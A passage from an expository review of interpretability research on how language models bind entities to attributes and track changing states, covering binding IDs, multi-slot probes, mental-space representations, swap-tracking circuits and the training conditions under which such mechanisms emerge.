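Another experiment suggests that meaning does matter. In one set of texts, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In another, he is a coach but has a negative attitude to the other three jobs. The jobs come in the same order in both sets, but their similarities in the grid grouped them by meaning, into two pairs in the first set and one job against three in the second. If the model had only counted the facts, the pattern would have been the same in both. It would help to repeat the experiments with texts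 in which half the stories introduce "lives in" first.

### Why other domains need a translation vector

A projection fitted to one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another. The researchers' explanation is that an activation also contains information about the domain, and that this information is not at right angles to the grid. In simplified form,

$$Wh = W(\text{index part}) + W(\text{domain part}).$$

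Within one domain, the last term is roughly constant and the regression can adjust for it. In a new domain it has a different value, which shifts all the predictions.

Even a small shift in the predictions can greatly lower $R^2$. The relation indices 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a variance of 1.25, so if a projection arranges them perfectly but every prediction is too high by one, $R^2$ is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. If every prediction is too high by two, it is −2.2. A low score therefore doesn't show that the grid points in a different direction.

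The remedy is to add a *translation vector* before projecting. To apply a projection for cities to a text about countries, the researchers used

$$\Delta^{(i,j)} = \mathbb E\big[h_{\text{city}}^{(i,j)} - h_{\text{country}}^{(i,j)}\big],$$

the average difference between the two domains for entity $i$ and relation $j$. The predictions improved, and they improved more than with random vectors or with a matrix trained to convert one domain's activations into the other's. The researchers conclude that the grid's location varies from domain to domain but that its structure is consistent.

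The test does not fully support this conclusion, because the formula gives each cell its own translation vector. Adding that vector moves the average country in a cell to the average city in the same cell, so the countries would land in the right places even if their cells were arranged completely differently. Choosing the vector also requires knowing the cell that the projection is supposed to predict. A stricter test would use a single vector for all twelve cells, or estimate the shift from eleven cells and test it on the twelfth.

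So there is no evidence yet for a universal subspace from which one fixed projection could read every binding. The domains may still share directions. Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors transferred from fruits to capitals, and because those vectors are differences within one domain, a constant offset cancels. That supports shared directions for the entity index, but the relation index has had no comparable test. The offset is a practical problem for using the grid to monitor a model. On real documents, the projection worked better for texts that resembled its training examples.

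### When an attribute is also an entity

In the text "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", Beth is both an attribute of Alice and an entity with her own attribute. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a text about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. Gemma-3-27B then treated Alice as Eve's mother, as we would expect from the exchange of France for Italy.

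The model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second half of the text still named Beth. The activations at the first "Eve" can't contain anything about a daughter, because the model had not yet read that part. They must therefore contain a label that also appears at the second "Beth". A label for "second person introduced" would explain this if the model gives a person the same label at each mention. Qin and colleagues call this label a symbol. They found the same pattern across 11 models and 14 kinds of relation, as long as the model could do the task.

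They also estimated how one name's activations differ between two roles. Adding and subtracting this difference made the model treat two people as if they had swapped places in the family, so names and roles combine additively here too.

Zhou describes the coordinates differently. For facts such as "Alice loves Bob", the activation at the end of a question depended mainly on which fact the question was about and which of the two people in that fact it asked for. The average activations for each combination of fact and person accounted for 65 to 82% of the variance in three models. Jose's home would be the fourth fact in this scheme, but the second person's second relation in the grid. Texts with several facts per person could be used to distinguish the two schemes, but Zhou's two-place facts were not designed for that.

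### Two entities on one token

The grid gives each attribute its own token. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a single token can hold information about two entities. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each described in four sentences that hinted at one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They tried to predict every character's trait from the activations at the full stops in layer 45 of 64.

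An ordinary probe would assume that "brave" looks the same wherever it appears. Theirs had several classifiers, called *slots*, and for each character it learned which slot to rely on at each token:

$$p_e = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{e,k}\, W_k^\top h\Big).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W_k$ is the classifier for slot $k$, $\alpha_{e,k}$ is the weight of that slot for character $e$, and $p_e$ is the predicted distribution over traits. With one slot, the probe was right 30% of the time, averaged over all characters and positions. Accuracy rose to 47% with two slots and 56% with four, where chance is about 7%.

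The slots specialised without explicit instruction. One predicted the trait of the character being described, and another predicted the trait of the previous character. So when Bob's description follows Alice's, the tokens describing Bob contain both his trait and hers. The traits of characters described earlier were harder to recover, except for those of the first character in the list.

The weights of the two slots had a correlation of 0.11, so "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" are nearly orthogonal directions. This is one way to avoid the superposition catastrophe. The model can add two traits into the same vector without mixing them up because each slot has its own directions, much as Smolensky's roles keep fillers apart.

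To find out what the model uses each slot for, Bogdan and Lindsey turned to shorter lists ("Alice is tall. Bob is cool.") and changed either Alice's own tokens or those of Bob, who comes next:

| Question | Effect of changing Alice's tokens | Effect of changing Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large | Clear |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Unclear | Clear |
| Is anyone tall? | Clear | Almost none |
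| What is the tall character's name? | Clear | None |

For the first question, patching the attention keys at Bob's tokens had more effect than patching the values, which suggests the model searches for the token whose previous character was Alice. For the question about opposites, adding "the previous character was uncool" to the inputs of the MLPs at "cool" made the model more likely to report a conflict, but adding it to the keys and values did not. The MLPs therefore seem to compare the two traits at that token.

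### Why the model may not use what a probe can read

Alice's height is present at Bob's tokens, and the question about opposites shows that the model can use such information, but it contributes nothing when the model is asked whether anyone is tall. This could be because the slots are nearly orthogonal. Suppose "this character is tall" is the direction (1, 0) and "the previous character was tall" is (0, 1). If a question about a tall character produces the query (1, 0), its match is 1 with Alice's tokens and 0 with Bob's. A probe can still read Alice's height from Bob's tokens because training lets it pick whatever direction works.

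Ignoring the copy may also prevent mistakes. If a search for the tall character matched Bob's tokens because Alice was tall, the model might retrieve the name "Bob". The model doesn't need the copy, because Alice's tokens already contain the answer.

It does lose something when a sentence leaves only one token for two facts. Bogdan and Lindsey used texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and had the model complete a sentence about who prepares or consumes what. The token "food" has to be bound to Alice as the preparer and to Bob as the consumer. If the model simply added labels for the people and the actions, the two objects would receive the same total:

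$$(\text{Alice} + \text{prepares}) + (\text{Bob} + \text{consumes}) = (\text{Alice} + \text{consumes}) + (\text{Bob} + \text{prepares}).$$

The left side belongs to "food" and the right side to "drinks". The earlier problem recurs, and a model that relied on these sums could only guess.

Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, regularly gave wrong answers. Even 75% accuracy would not show that a model had stored both bindings for each object, since it could reach that score by storing one and guessing the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest frontier models in the comparison, succeeded most consistently.

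Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can store its own fact, than with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". This supports the idea that the shared token is the problem, but the second construction is also rarer, so some of the errors may come from parsing it.

How the frontier models succeed is unknown, because their activations are not public. They may have a vector for each combination of person and action, or use separate slots on the same token. They may also avoid the problem by storing one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop. The test required an immediate answer, so it provides little evidence about models that can first write out their reasoning. Those models often restate such a sentence as two simple ones, so each fact gets its own token.

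### One thing in reality, in a picture and in a belief

A cup can be blue in reality and green in a painting. The entity and the relation are the same in both cases, so both colours would go in the same cell of the grid. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues looked for a further label that records the context in which a value holds. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called these contexts *mental spaces*.

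A typical text gave the cup's real colour in one sentence and its colour in the painting in another, then ended with "Consider the cup." The order of the first two sentences varied at random. Besides paintings, the texts covered eight other kinds of space, including beliefs, dreams, films and hypothetical situations. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B.

Probes at the final "cup" in Qwen recovered the real colour 96% of the time and the painted one 94%. That accuracy alone is poor evidence of binding, because when the text also described a bowl, probes at "cup" could read the bowl's colours almost as well as the cup's. The small advantage for the cup disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The model probably retrieves the colour from the earlier sentences, as in a lookback, rather than relying on a copy stored at the last mention.

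The additive test measures the interaction between things and spaces. Feng and Steinhardt did not measure the corresponding interaction for binding IDs. The researchers collected activations for different things in different spaces and checked how much of the variation a sum of two terms could explain, one for the thing and one for the space. The sum explained 92 to 95% of the variation in the three models, and changing the wording of the sentence about reality made almost no difference.

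This means that any interaction is small overall, but it could still be large compared with the effect of the space. If the thing accounted for 90% of the variation, the space for 3% and their interaction for 7%, the sum would explain 93%, even though most of the space's influence would depend on the thing. Such dependence is less likely given that a direction that distinguished painting from reality at "cup" did the same at "bowl" in 88 to 100% of cases.

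Adding or swapping an average difference was not enough to change the space. In Qwen, swapping activations along the average difference between the spaces produced the painted colour 58% of the time, the same rate as swapping along a random direction. The researchers therefore trained a subspace to produce the intended answer when they exchanged its contents between two texts. A one-dimensional subspace produced that answer 88% of the time, and a four-dimensional one 100% of the time. A subspace trained on one kind of space also worked for others. On a scale where 0 is a random subspace and 1 is full control, the average score was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3.

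Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied belief in more detail using larger models. Their texts stated, for example, that Anna believes the cup is blue but the cup is really red. They trained a subspace at the colour word to change what the model said Anna thinks. The same subspace changed answers about reality 87 to 95% as effectively in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They call this subspace a *value slot* because it holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

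A different subspace, at the end of the question, determined which colour the model retrieved. When the researchers copied its contents from a text about another object in another colour, a question that would normally get the real colour got the believed one in every case, and never the colour from the other text. The subspace therefore acts as a pointer to a space, either belief or reality, and doesn't carry a colour. The subspaces for belief and reality were nearly orthogonal, and neither could substitute well for the other.

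Trained subspaces can affect a model's output through routes the model doesn't normally use, as Liu and Chen found with trained patches. The researchers therefore also removed the pointer from OLMo-2 without copying anything in. Correct answers about beliefs fell from 96% to 0% and those about reality from 100% to 2%, while removing a random subspace had almost no effect.

Colours in belief and reality share a value slot, but they still carry a label for one or the other, since a probe at the colour word could tell the two apart perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The additive formula would predict both the shared slot and the label. If the activation is the sum of a colour and a label for the space, exchanging only the colour part should change answers about both belief and reality without changing the label, just as exchanging the country leaves a binding ID in place. The label could then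 serve as the address that the pointer matches. Steele and colleagues did not test this match, which would require experiments on queries and keys.

The slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. If Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue but did not see Ben paint it red, Carol should think it is blue. In the base models, a subspace trained on stated beliefs largely controlled these inferred ones, and one trained on inferred beliefs largely controlled stated ones. But the colour gets into the slot differently for the two kinds of belief. Changing whom Carol saw reversed the inferred belief in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas adding a sentence about who saw what never changed a stated belief.

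Changing the attribute a model reports does not always change what it concludes from that attribute. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Swapping one trained subspace changed the reported colour every time but never the recipient. Swapping another changed the recipient every time but the colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time.

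Spaces can also contain other spaces, as when someone has a belief about what a painting shows. In three model families, such a combination used the same value slot as the simpler space but had its own pointer. Possibility was an exception. When one sentence stated what a person believes and another stated what the person might believe, the models often gave the actual belief for both.

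## What happens to a binding when the situation changes?

Suppose a text says that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then adds "Swap the items of Box S and Box R." A model should now answer "sock" when asked what is in Box R, even though "sock" originally received the same binding ID as Box S.

The model reads from left to right, so it can't go back and relabel the sock. It could still write a new record at the tokens after the swap, listing what every box now contains, and read the answer from there. Or it could keep the original bindings, make a note of the swap, and apply the note when a question comes. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg call the first possibility a *global state update* and the second *retrieval conditioned rebinding*. If the boxes have labels 0, 1 and 2, the second amounts to changing which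 label the model looks for:

$$\rho(0) = 1, \qquad \rho(1) = 0, \qquad \rho(2) = 2.$$

When asked about Box R, the model starts from label 0, which the swap changes to 1, so it retrieves the object that has had label 1 all along.

### One swap

Oh and Demberg tested two Gemma and two Llama models. They first patched single tokens, layer by layer, to see where each piece of information affects the answer. Information about the sock went directly from the word "sock" to the end of the prompt, in later layers. Information about the two boxes affected the answer from the swap sentence onwards, not at their first mention. If the model had copied the sock into a new record for Box R, it should no longer have needed the original word.

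This doesn't exclude a new record made only of labels, such as "Box R now has label 1". In a second, more informative test, the researchers patched the full stop after the swap sentence and asked about each of the three boxes. If that token held a complete record, the patch should have affected the answers for all the boxes involved, but it had only a local effect. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect. The full stop therefore seems to contain a note about the swap rather than a new list, although this test could have missed a list spread over several words of the sentence.

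Path patching then identified five groups of attention heads, much like those in the circuit for unchanged lists. Group E supplies the original binding, group D passes on information about the swap, and group C updates the place to look. At the colon, group B turns the result into a pointer, which group A uses to fetch the object. The table compares accuracy with and without the other heads, counting an answer as correct if the right object scored highest among the candidates:

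| Model | Heads in circuit | Whole model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The later steps are better established than the earlier ones. In Gemma-2-9B, pruning left only one head in group D and none in group E, perhaps because the original binding is already available in the residual stream.

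To check that group B carries a pointer, the researchers used a second text that lists Box S before Box R. In that text, the right object for Box R after the swap is the first one mentioned. They copied only group B's attention pattern from this text into the original, and the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original, rose by 6.79. In a control, the second text kept the order but replaced the sock with an egg, and the score of "egg" rose by only 0.26. This control is a weak test, because an attention pattern determines which positions a head reads from and contains no words, so the evidence that these heads help select the position comes from the rise for "rabbit".

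The last experiment shifted the binding IDs in group B's queries and keys. Changing the query, or exchanging the two pairs' keys, should redirect attention to the other pair. Changing the query together with the original pair's keys should cancel the effect, like the double exchange of labels in CAPITALS. The table shows the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the other pair and attention to the original one:

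| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

A value of 2.66 means the ratio grows to about 14 times its size. Gemma-2-9B behaves as it would if it matched two IDs, including the cancellation when both are changed. In the Llama models, changing the keys has an effect, changing the query has hardly any, and changing both cancels little or none of the effect. The evidence for matching in Gemma comes largely from Gemma-2-9B, because the effects in Gemma-3-12B are small, and changing its query switched which pair got the most attention less often than a change in a random direction did (4% versus 8%).

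Attention can also shift without changing the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the keys at the boxes alone moved attention almost as much as changing the keys at the objects, but only the change at the objects affected the answer.

### Up to twelve changes

Tang and colleagues studied longer histories, using texts that describe seven boxes and then up to twelve operations. Each operation puts a new object into a box, removes an object, or moves one to another box. They ran most experiments on CodeLlama-13B and further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

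They trained two kinds of probe on the activation at the last token, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". The first predicted which box each object was in. For objects that the text mentioned, its accuracy stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The second predicted only whether an object was in the queried box, and its accuracy reached nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5. The activation at the last token thus encodes what is in the queried box, but the probe could not reliably recover the contents of the other boxes from it.

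The researchers also probed the box labels in the operation sentences for the boxes' current contents, in case an inventory exists earlier in the text. In CodeLlama, the probe found 29% of the objects in the boxes, and only 13% of the objects it reported were correct. At the last token, the figures were 63% and 57%.

Tang and colleagues conclude that models collect the relevant sentences in parallel once they reach the question, rather than working through the changes in order, one layer after another. If models worked in order, probes for earlier states of the box should succeed in earlier layers than probes for its final state. But all the probes did best in about the same layers, with lower accuracy for the earlier states.

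Failed probes are weaker evidence than successful patches, since a record may exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The prompts also had no instructions or worked examples, and Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents of a box in 26 to 56% of cases, depending on how many operations affected that box. Two worked examples raised this to between 57 and 91%, but the researchers did not probe for an inventory with those examples in the prompt.

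The evidence about individual operations is more direct. An instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1" creates a binding in much the same way as the original description does. The two cases involve partly different attention heads, but the order information lies in the same subspace, so directions chosen for one worked equally well for the other.

Removal works differently. When a text said that someone had removed an object, CodeLlama ranked that object lower among the possible answers, even if the question was about a different box. Probes could read a "removed" tag at both the object and the box label in the removal sentence, and more accurately at the box label. But when the researchers deleted the directions the probes used, only the deletion at the object made the model name the object again. The tag that affects the answer apparently marks the object as gone without specifying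 which box it was removed from.

In the original dataset this shortcut is harmless, because no object is in two boxes. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of text in which it should cause errors, with 300 examples of each. The table gives the share in which the model wrongly left out the object:

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; remove the hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
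| A pill is in Box 0 and another in Box 3; remove the pill from Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The request in the first row is impossible, so a model might leave out the hat because it treats the text as mistaken. The second row doesn't have this ambiguity. Deleting the tag brought back the missing object in 59 to 74% of the failures in the first two rows, which supports the proposed cause. In the third row, it did so in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to recognise which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B almost always got this order right, so it can't simply be suppressing every object that was removed at some point in the text.

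### Do the two accounts conflict?

Oh and Demberg regard their results as consistent with those of Tang and colleagues, and the two studies do agree on the main point. Neither finds that the model builds a complete new inventory after a change. In both, the model stores a small amount of information about a swap or removal while reading, then combines it with the original bindings when it reaches the question. "Late aggregation" is a reasonable name for the combining step, but the model stores the information about the change earlier.

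The tasks differ in what the model has to combine. Tang and colleagues' operations name the object, as in "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The last sentence about the apple determines where it is, so a model can find the answer without following every step. "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names no object, so the model has to link the two boxes to find the sock.

With one swap, that is a single step. Suppose the text then also swaps Boxes S and T, and the question is about Box T. Its contents came from Box S, and before that from Box R, so the answer is the rabbit. The model has to apply the swaps in reverse:

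$$\rho_{\text{first}}\big(\rho_{\text{second}}(2)\big) = \rho_{\text{first}}(1) = 0.$$

In the opposite order, label 2 would lead to label 1 and the wrong answer, "sock", so collecting both sentences in parallel is not enough here. Oh and Demberg repeated some tests with five boxes and a second swap and got consistent results, but the second swap was a distractor. They leave chains of swaps to future work.

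Models can also learn another way to handle such chains. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned transformers to give the full arrangement of a set of objects after every rearrangement. The models combined pairs of neighbouring rearrangements in one layer and pairs of neighbouring results in the next, so eight rearrangements need about three layers instead of eight. So a transformer can maintain an up-to-date arrangement as it reads, at least when its training requires one at every step. Tang and colleagues suspect the reason their models don't do this is that the text names the objects being moved.

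Recent models are also much worse at tracking swaps than new values. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on long sequences of changes to variables. All did well when every change gave a variable a new value. When some changes swapped two variables, accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. We would expect this difference if models gather information late and have trouble with long chains, though these tests can't show the mechanism.

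### A record of what the text said

A binding vector seems to last, but it records the original statement. After the swap, "sock" still has the label it got with Box S, so matching labels at the original words would give the situation before the swap. In Oh and Demberg's account, the current situation follows from those labels together with the note about the swap. The binding vector has an even smaller role in Tang and colleagues' account of removal, because the model suppresses the object through a tag that isn't tied to any box.

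*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) found a similar division between events and their results. In stories about people carrying objects between rooms, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activation at the end of each sentence located the objects only 42% of the time. Liu then trained a decoder to track where people were and who held what, using each sentence's activation to decide what had changed. Given a fixed rule that objects move with whoever holds them, the decoder reached 98%, or 97% when it could use only the preceding sentences. The activations evidently contain the events, which the decoder combines to work out where the objects are. Liu did not intervene on the model, so this doesn't show how the model itself answers.

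Old bindings that remain in place can also compete with new ones. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, repeatedly changed a variable's value and asked for the latest one. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. In a related test with dialogues about preferences, when the model answered with an old value, a probe at the answer position still gave the current one a mean probability of 85%. The model still had the current value, but in these cases it attended more to the old ones.

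Even a correct update may not last through the rest of a dialogue. In the small model Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key at the update with one from a successful run. This corrected 93% of the errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 9% when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

Larger models that reason before answering can handle more changes, but they also have limits. After logs of 2,048 operations in which items kept changing places, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, though nine of its responses were cut off by the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the current contents directly.

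## What makes a network learn to use binding IDs?

Nobody builds binding IDs into a language model, so they must come from training. Trained models differ in size, architecture and data all at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes binding IDs to form. Li and Webb therefore trained networks from scratch on a very small binding task and changed one condition at a time.

Each input consisted of two pairs and a query, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". The real inputs used arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of about 20,000, in new pairings each time. The main network was a transformer with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers.

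Li and Webb intervened at the query, whereas Feng and Steinhardt applied their mean interventions to the names and countries in the text. Li and Webb subtracted the average activation for queries about one pair and added the average for queries about the other. They computed the averages from half of the entities and tested on the other half, so the added vector could not contain anything specific to the test entities. The flip rate is the share of outputs that changed to exactly the other entity's attribute.

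| What varied | Condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Roles in training | Any token can be an entity or an attribute | 100% |
| | Every token is always one or always the other | 44% |
| Vocabulary | 5 tokens | 23% |
| | All larger vocabularies | At or near 100% |
| Architecture | Transformer | 100% |
| | Network without attention | 100% |

Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the training data, not the architecture, is the main cause of such mechanisms.

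### Why varied data would make shortcuts fail

With a vocabulary of five, there are 5 × 4 ways to choose the entities, 5 × 4 ways to choose the attributes and two possible queries, which makes at most 800 inputs. A network with tens of millions of parameters can memorise the answers.

Training keeps reinforcing a general procedure for finding the queried entity's pair because it helps with every input. A separate rule for each pair, such as "if 'tall' follows 'Bob' and the query is 'Bob', answer 'tall'", would be simpler to learn, but it would almost never help with the next input. The 20,000 tokens form about 400 million ordered pairs, and the 5 million training inputs, with two pairs each, cover at most 2.5% of those.

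This agrees with older results on how networks learn to use their context. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reported that transformers learn to use context more when the training data has many rare classes and when the meanings of items change. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a kind of arithmetic in which the symbols' meanings changed from one sequence to the next. The networks could not rely on stored meanings, so they learned to work from the equations in the sequence, for example by copying the answer for *yx* when asked about *xy*.

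The argument about shortcuts explains the effect of vocabulary better than the effect of fixed roles. If half of the 20,000 tokens are always entities and the other half are always attributes, there are still 100 million possible pairs. Training covers at most a tenth of them, so rules for individual pairs would still fail.

The way Li and Webb tested these networks suggests another explanation for the drop to 44%. In their experiments on fixed roles, apparently including the one on binding, they measured flips on inputs that reversed the roles, so tokens seen only as attributes in training appeared as entities. To find the right pair, a network has to compare the query with the earlier entities. If "tall" is never a query in training, learning to make that comparison for "tall" wouldn't lower the training loss. The mechanism may therefore still work for familiar queries but not extend to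 unfamiliar ones. Measuring flips on inputs with the usual roles would help test this.

The difference matters because roles in real text are often fairly stable. In sentences about where people live, names are nearly always the entities and countries the attributes, but language models still have binding IDs for both.

### What the network carries at the query

Li and Webb also patched individual attention heads at the query. In their first experiment, the two inputs had the same pairs in opposite order:

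- Source: Alice friendly Bob tall Alice
- Original: Bob tall Alice friendly Alice

The right answer to both is "friendly", so copying a head that carries the name "Alice" or the word "friendly" from the source should change nothing. Copying a head that carries "first pair", however, should make the network answer "tall". Only two heads, both in the first layer, had a strong effect of this kind.

In the second experiment, the original was "Alice tall Bob friendly Alice", so only the attributes had changed places. A head that carries the word "friendly" should make the network answer "friendly" instead of "tall". This effect was spread over many heads in layers 2 to 6, counting from 0. The network seems to work out which pair the query belongs to and then fetch the attribute, much as in a lookback.

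They then compared the heads' outputs across 20 sets of tokens, each in both orders. The heads from the first experiment produced similar outputs whenever the query belonged to the first pair, whatever the tokens were, and likewise for the second pair. The heads that fetch the attribute showed this pattern too, but their outputs also depended on the tokens.

These analyses support the flip experiment by showing that the query acquires information that doesn't depend on particular words. That information could equally well be called an order index, since the patch transfers "first" to an input in which Alice comes second.

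### A network without attention

The network without attention was a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP). Unlike the MLPs inside a transformer, it received all the tokens at once, as a single list of 1,024 numbers, so it could combine information from any part of the input from the first layer on.

The perceptron's flip rate of 100% is surprising if binding IDs depend on matching queries with keys. However, the intervention was slightly different. The perceptron has no separate activation for the query, so Li and Webb added the difference vector to its whole internal state. The flips show that this state contains a general signal for "first pair" or "second pair", but not that an entity and its attribute share a label. The perceptron hardly needs a shared label, because each attribute always appears in the same part of the list. Li and Webb leave open how the perceptron implements the mechanism.

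Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, had already found that perceptrons can learn to use examples in their input, and that more varied training data makes them do this instead of memorising. But when they had to infer a linear rule from pairs of numbers, plain perceptrons failed completely with more than 26 examples, while transformers still did well. *Data Distributional Properties* likewise found that the data that made transformers use their context did not do the same for recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time. So even if the choice of architecture makes no difference with two pairs, it may make a large difference with twenty.

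A network's architecture can affect how fast it learns, even in small tasks. Li and Webb also trained networks to continue patterns such as ABA or ABB with new tokens. The perceptron reached its best accuracy after about 40,000 training steps, and the transformer after about 20,000.

### Stages in learning to bind variables

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) followed a 12-layer transformer through training on a harder task. Each input was a program with 16 assignments and a query. A line could give a variable a digit, as in "b = 8", or the value of an earlier variable, as in "q = b". If the program also contained "z = q" and the query was about z, the model would have to follow three steps to get from z to 8. The chains had up to four steps, and every program contained other chains as distractors.

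The network learned in three stages:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but not the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Rises to 56% | Often answers with the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises above 99% | Follows the chain |

The shortcut in the second stage worked so well because the researchers favoured long chains when generating the programs, and long chains tend to start on an early line. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same stages.

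To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original. The digit moved from one line of the chain to the next, mostly in layers 6 to 9, before reaching the query. One attention head served both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network represents these steps similarly.

At the last token of an assignment, one subspace holds the digit and another holds the name of the variable on the left. Swapping only the digit part had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name part did in 87%. The network therefore stores a value together with its variable's name and uses the name as an address. This mechanism is lexical and doesn't use an abstract label like a binding ID.

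The trained network kept the early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still sent that digit directly to the end of the program in an early layer. When Wu and colleagues changed the length of the programs, accuracy for these answers fell sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. Accuracy stayed high for answers on later lines, where the network could even follow chains of 13 steps. A network can therefore score above 99.9% on its usual test while using a general mechanism for some inputs and a fragile shortcut for others.

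Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found that a two-layer transformer learned in stages to solve problems such as "c=1, b=17, b+19". It learned to add plain numbers within the first 5,000 training steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables then rose suddenly, between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when attention began to match each variable in the sum with its assignment. Much later, the network corrected its remaining errors on variables that never appeared in certain positions in the sum during training.

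The researchers put random padding between the assignments so that the network couldn't rely on fixed token positions. It learned to copy each variable's name to its number and compare that copy with the name in the sum, so this network, too, used names as addresses.

Varied data evidently pushes networks to use the context, but it doesn't always lead to binding IDs. Li and Webb's inputs had 20,000 possible tokens and a fixed layout, which favours a label for "first" or "second". The other two tasks had only 26 and 12 variable names, and the required value could be in many places, which favours matching names. Either the vocabulary size or the layout could be responsible. Training networks with the same vocabulary on fixed and variable layouts would separate the two effects.

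A network may also give correct answers long before it has such a label. On the ABA and ABB patterns with only 50 tokens, Li and Webb's 12-layer transformer reached 95% accuracy with a flip rate of zero, and flips became common only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer network took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Feng and Steinhardt, by contrast, found that interventions work better in larger models, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

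### Can these results explain large language models?

In Li and Webb's binding task, the attributes are always the second and fourth tokens, so token position, order index and binding ID coincide. The transformer also has GPT-2's learned position vectors. A signal at the query that means "fetch the fourth token" would be enough to produce a 100% flip rate.

In the lookback account's terms, the flips are evidence for a pointer at the query, but not that the network attaches an address to the pairs. Feng and Steinhardt tested for the address in LLaMA by swapping labels at the names and countries. The small networks would need the same test, preferably after training with filler of varying length between the pairs and with some attributes in a different order from their entities.

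Language models may also solve this task differently. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B lists of adjacent pairs such as "Anna Oslo", followed by a query such as "Anna". They disrupted the information about "Anna" that the model carries forward to "Oslo", which reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one. Restoring only the attention keys at "Oslo" brought back 98% of the lost lead. Qwen therefore finds the value at least partly by the word before it, in inputs with almost the same form as Li and Webb's. The experiment doesn't rule out that order also contributes.

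In small networks that combine attention with a recurrent memory, Cheng and colleagues found that a strong memory could produce high recall even when the network carried little information from the first word of a pair to the second, so high recall alone does not show that a network carries this information.

Two pairs are also an unusually easy case. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, trained small transformers to recall different numbers of pairs. In the runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs made training take four to six times as long. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that large models combine order with other information in long lists, but training on two pairs does little to reward this. On the pattern task, Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three types of attention head that *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support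 Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes in Llama3-70B.

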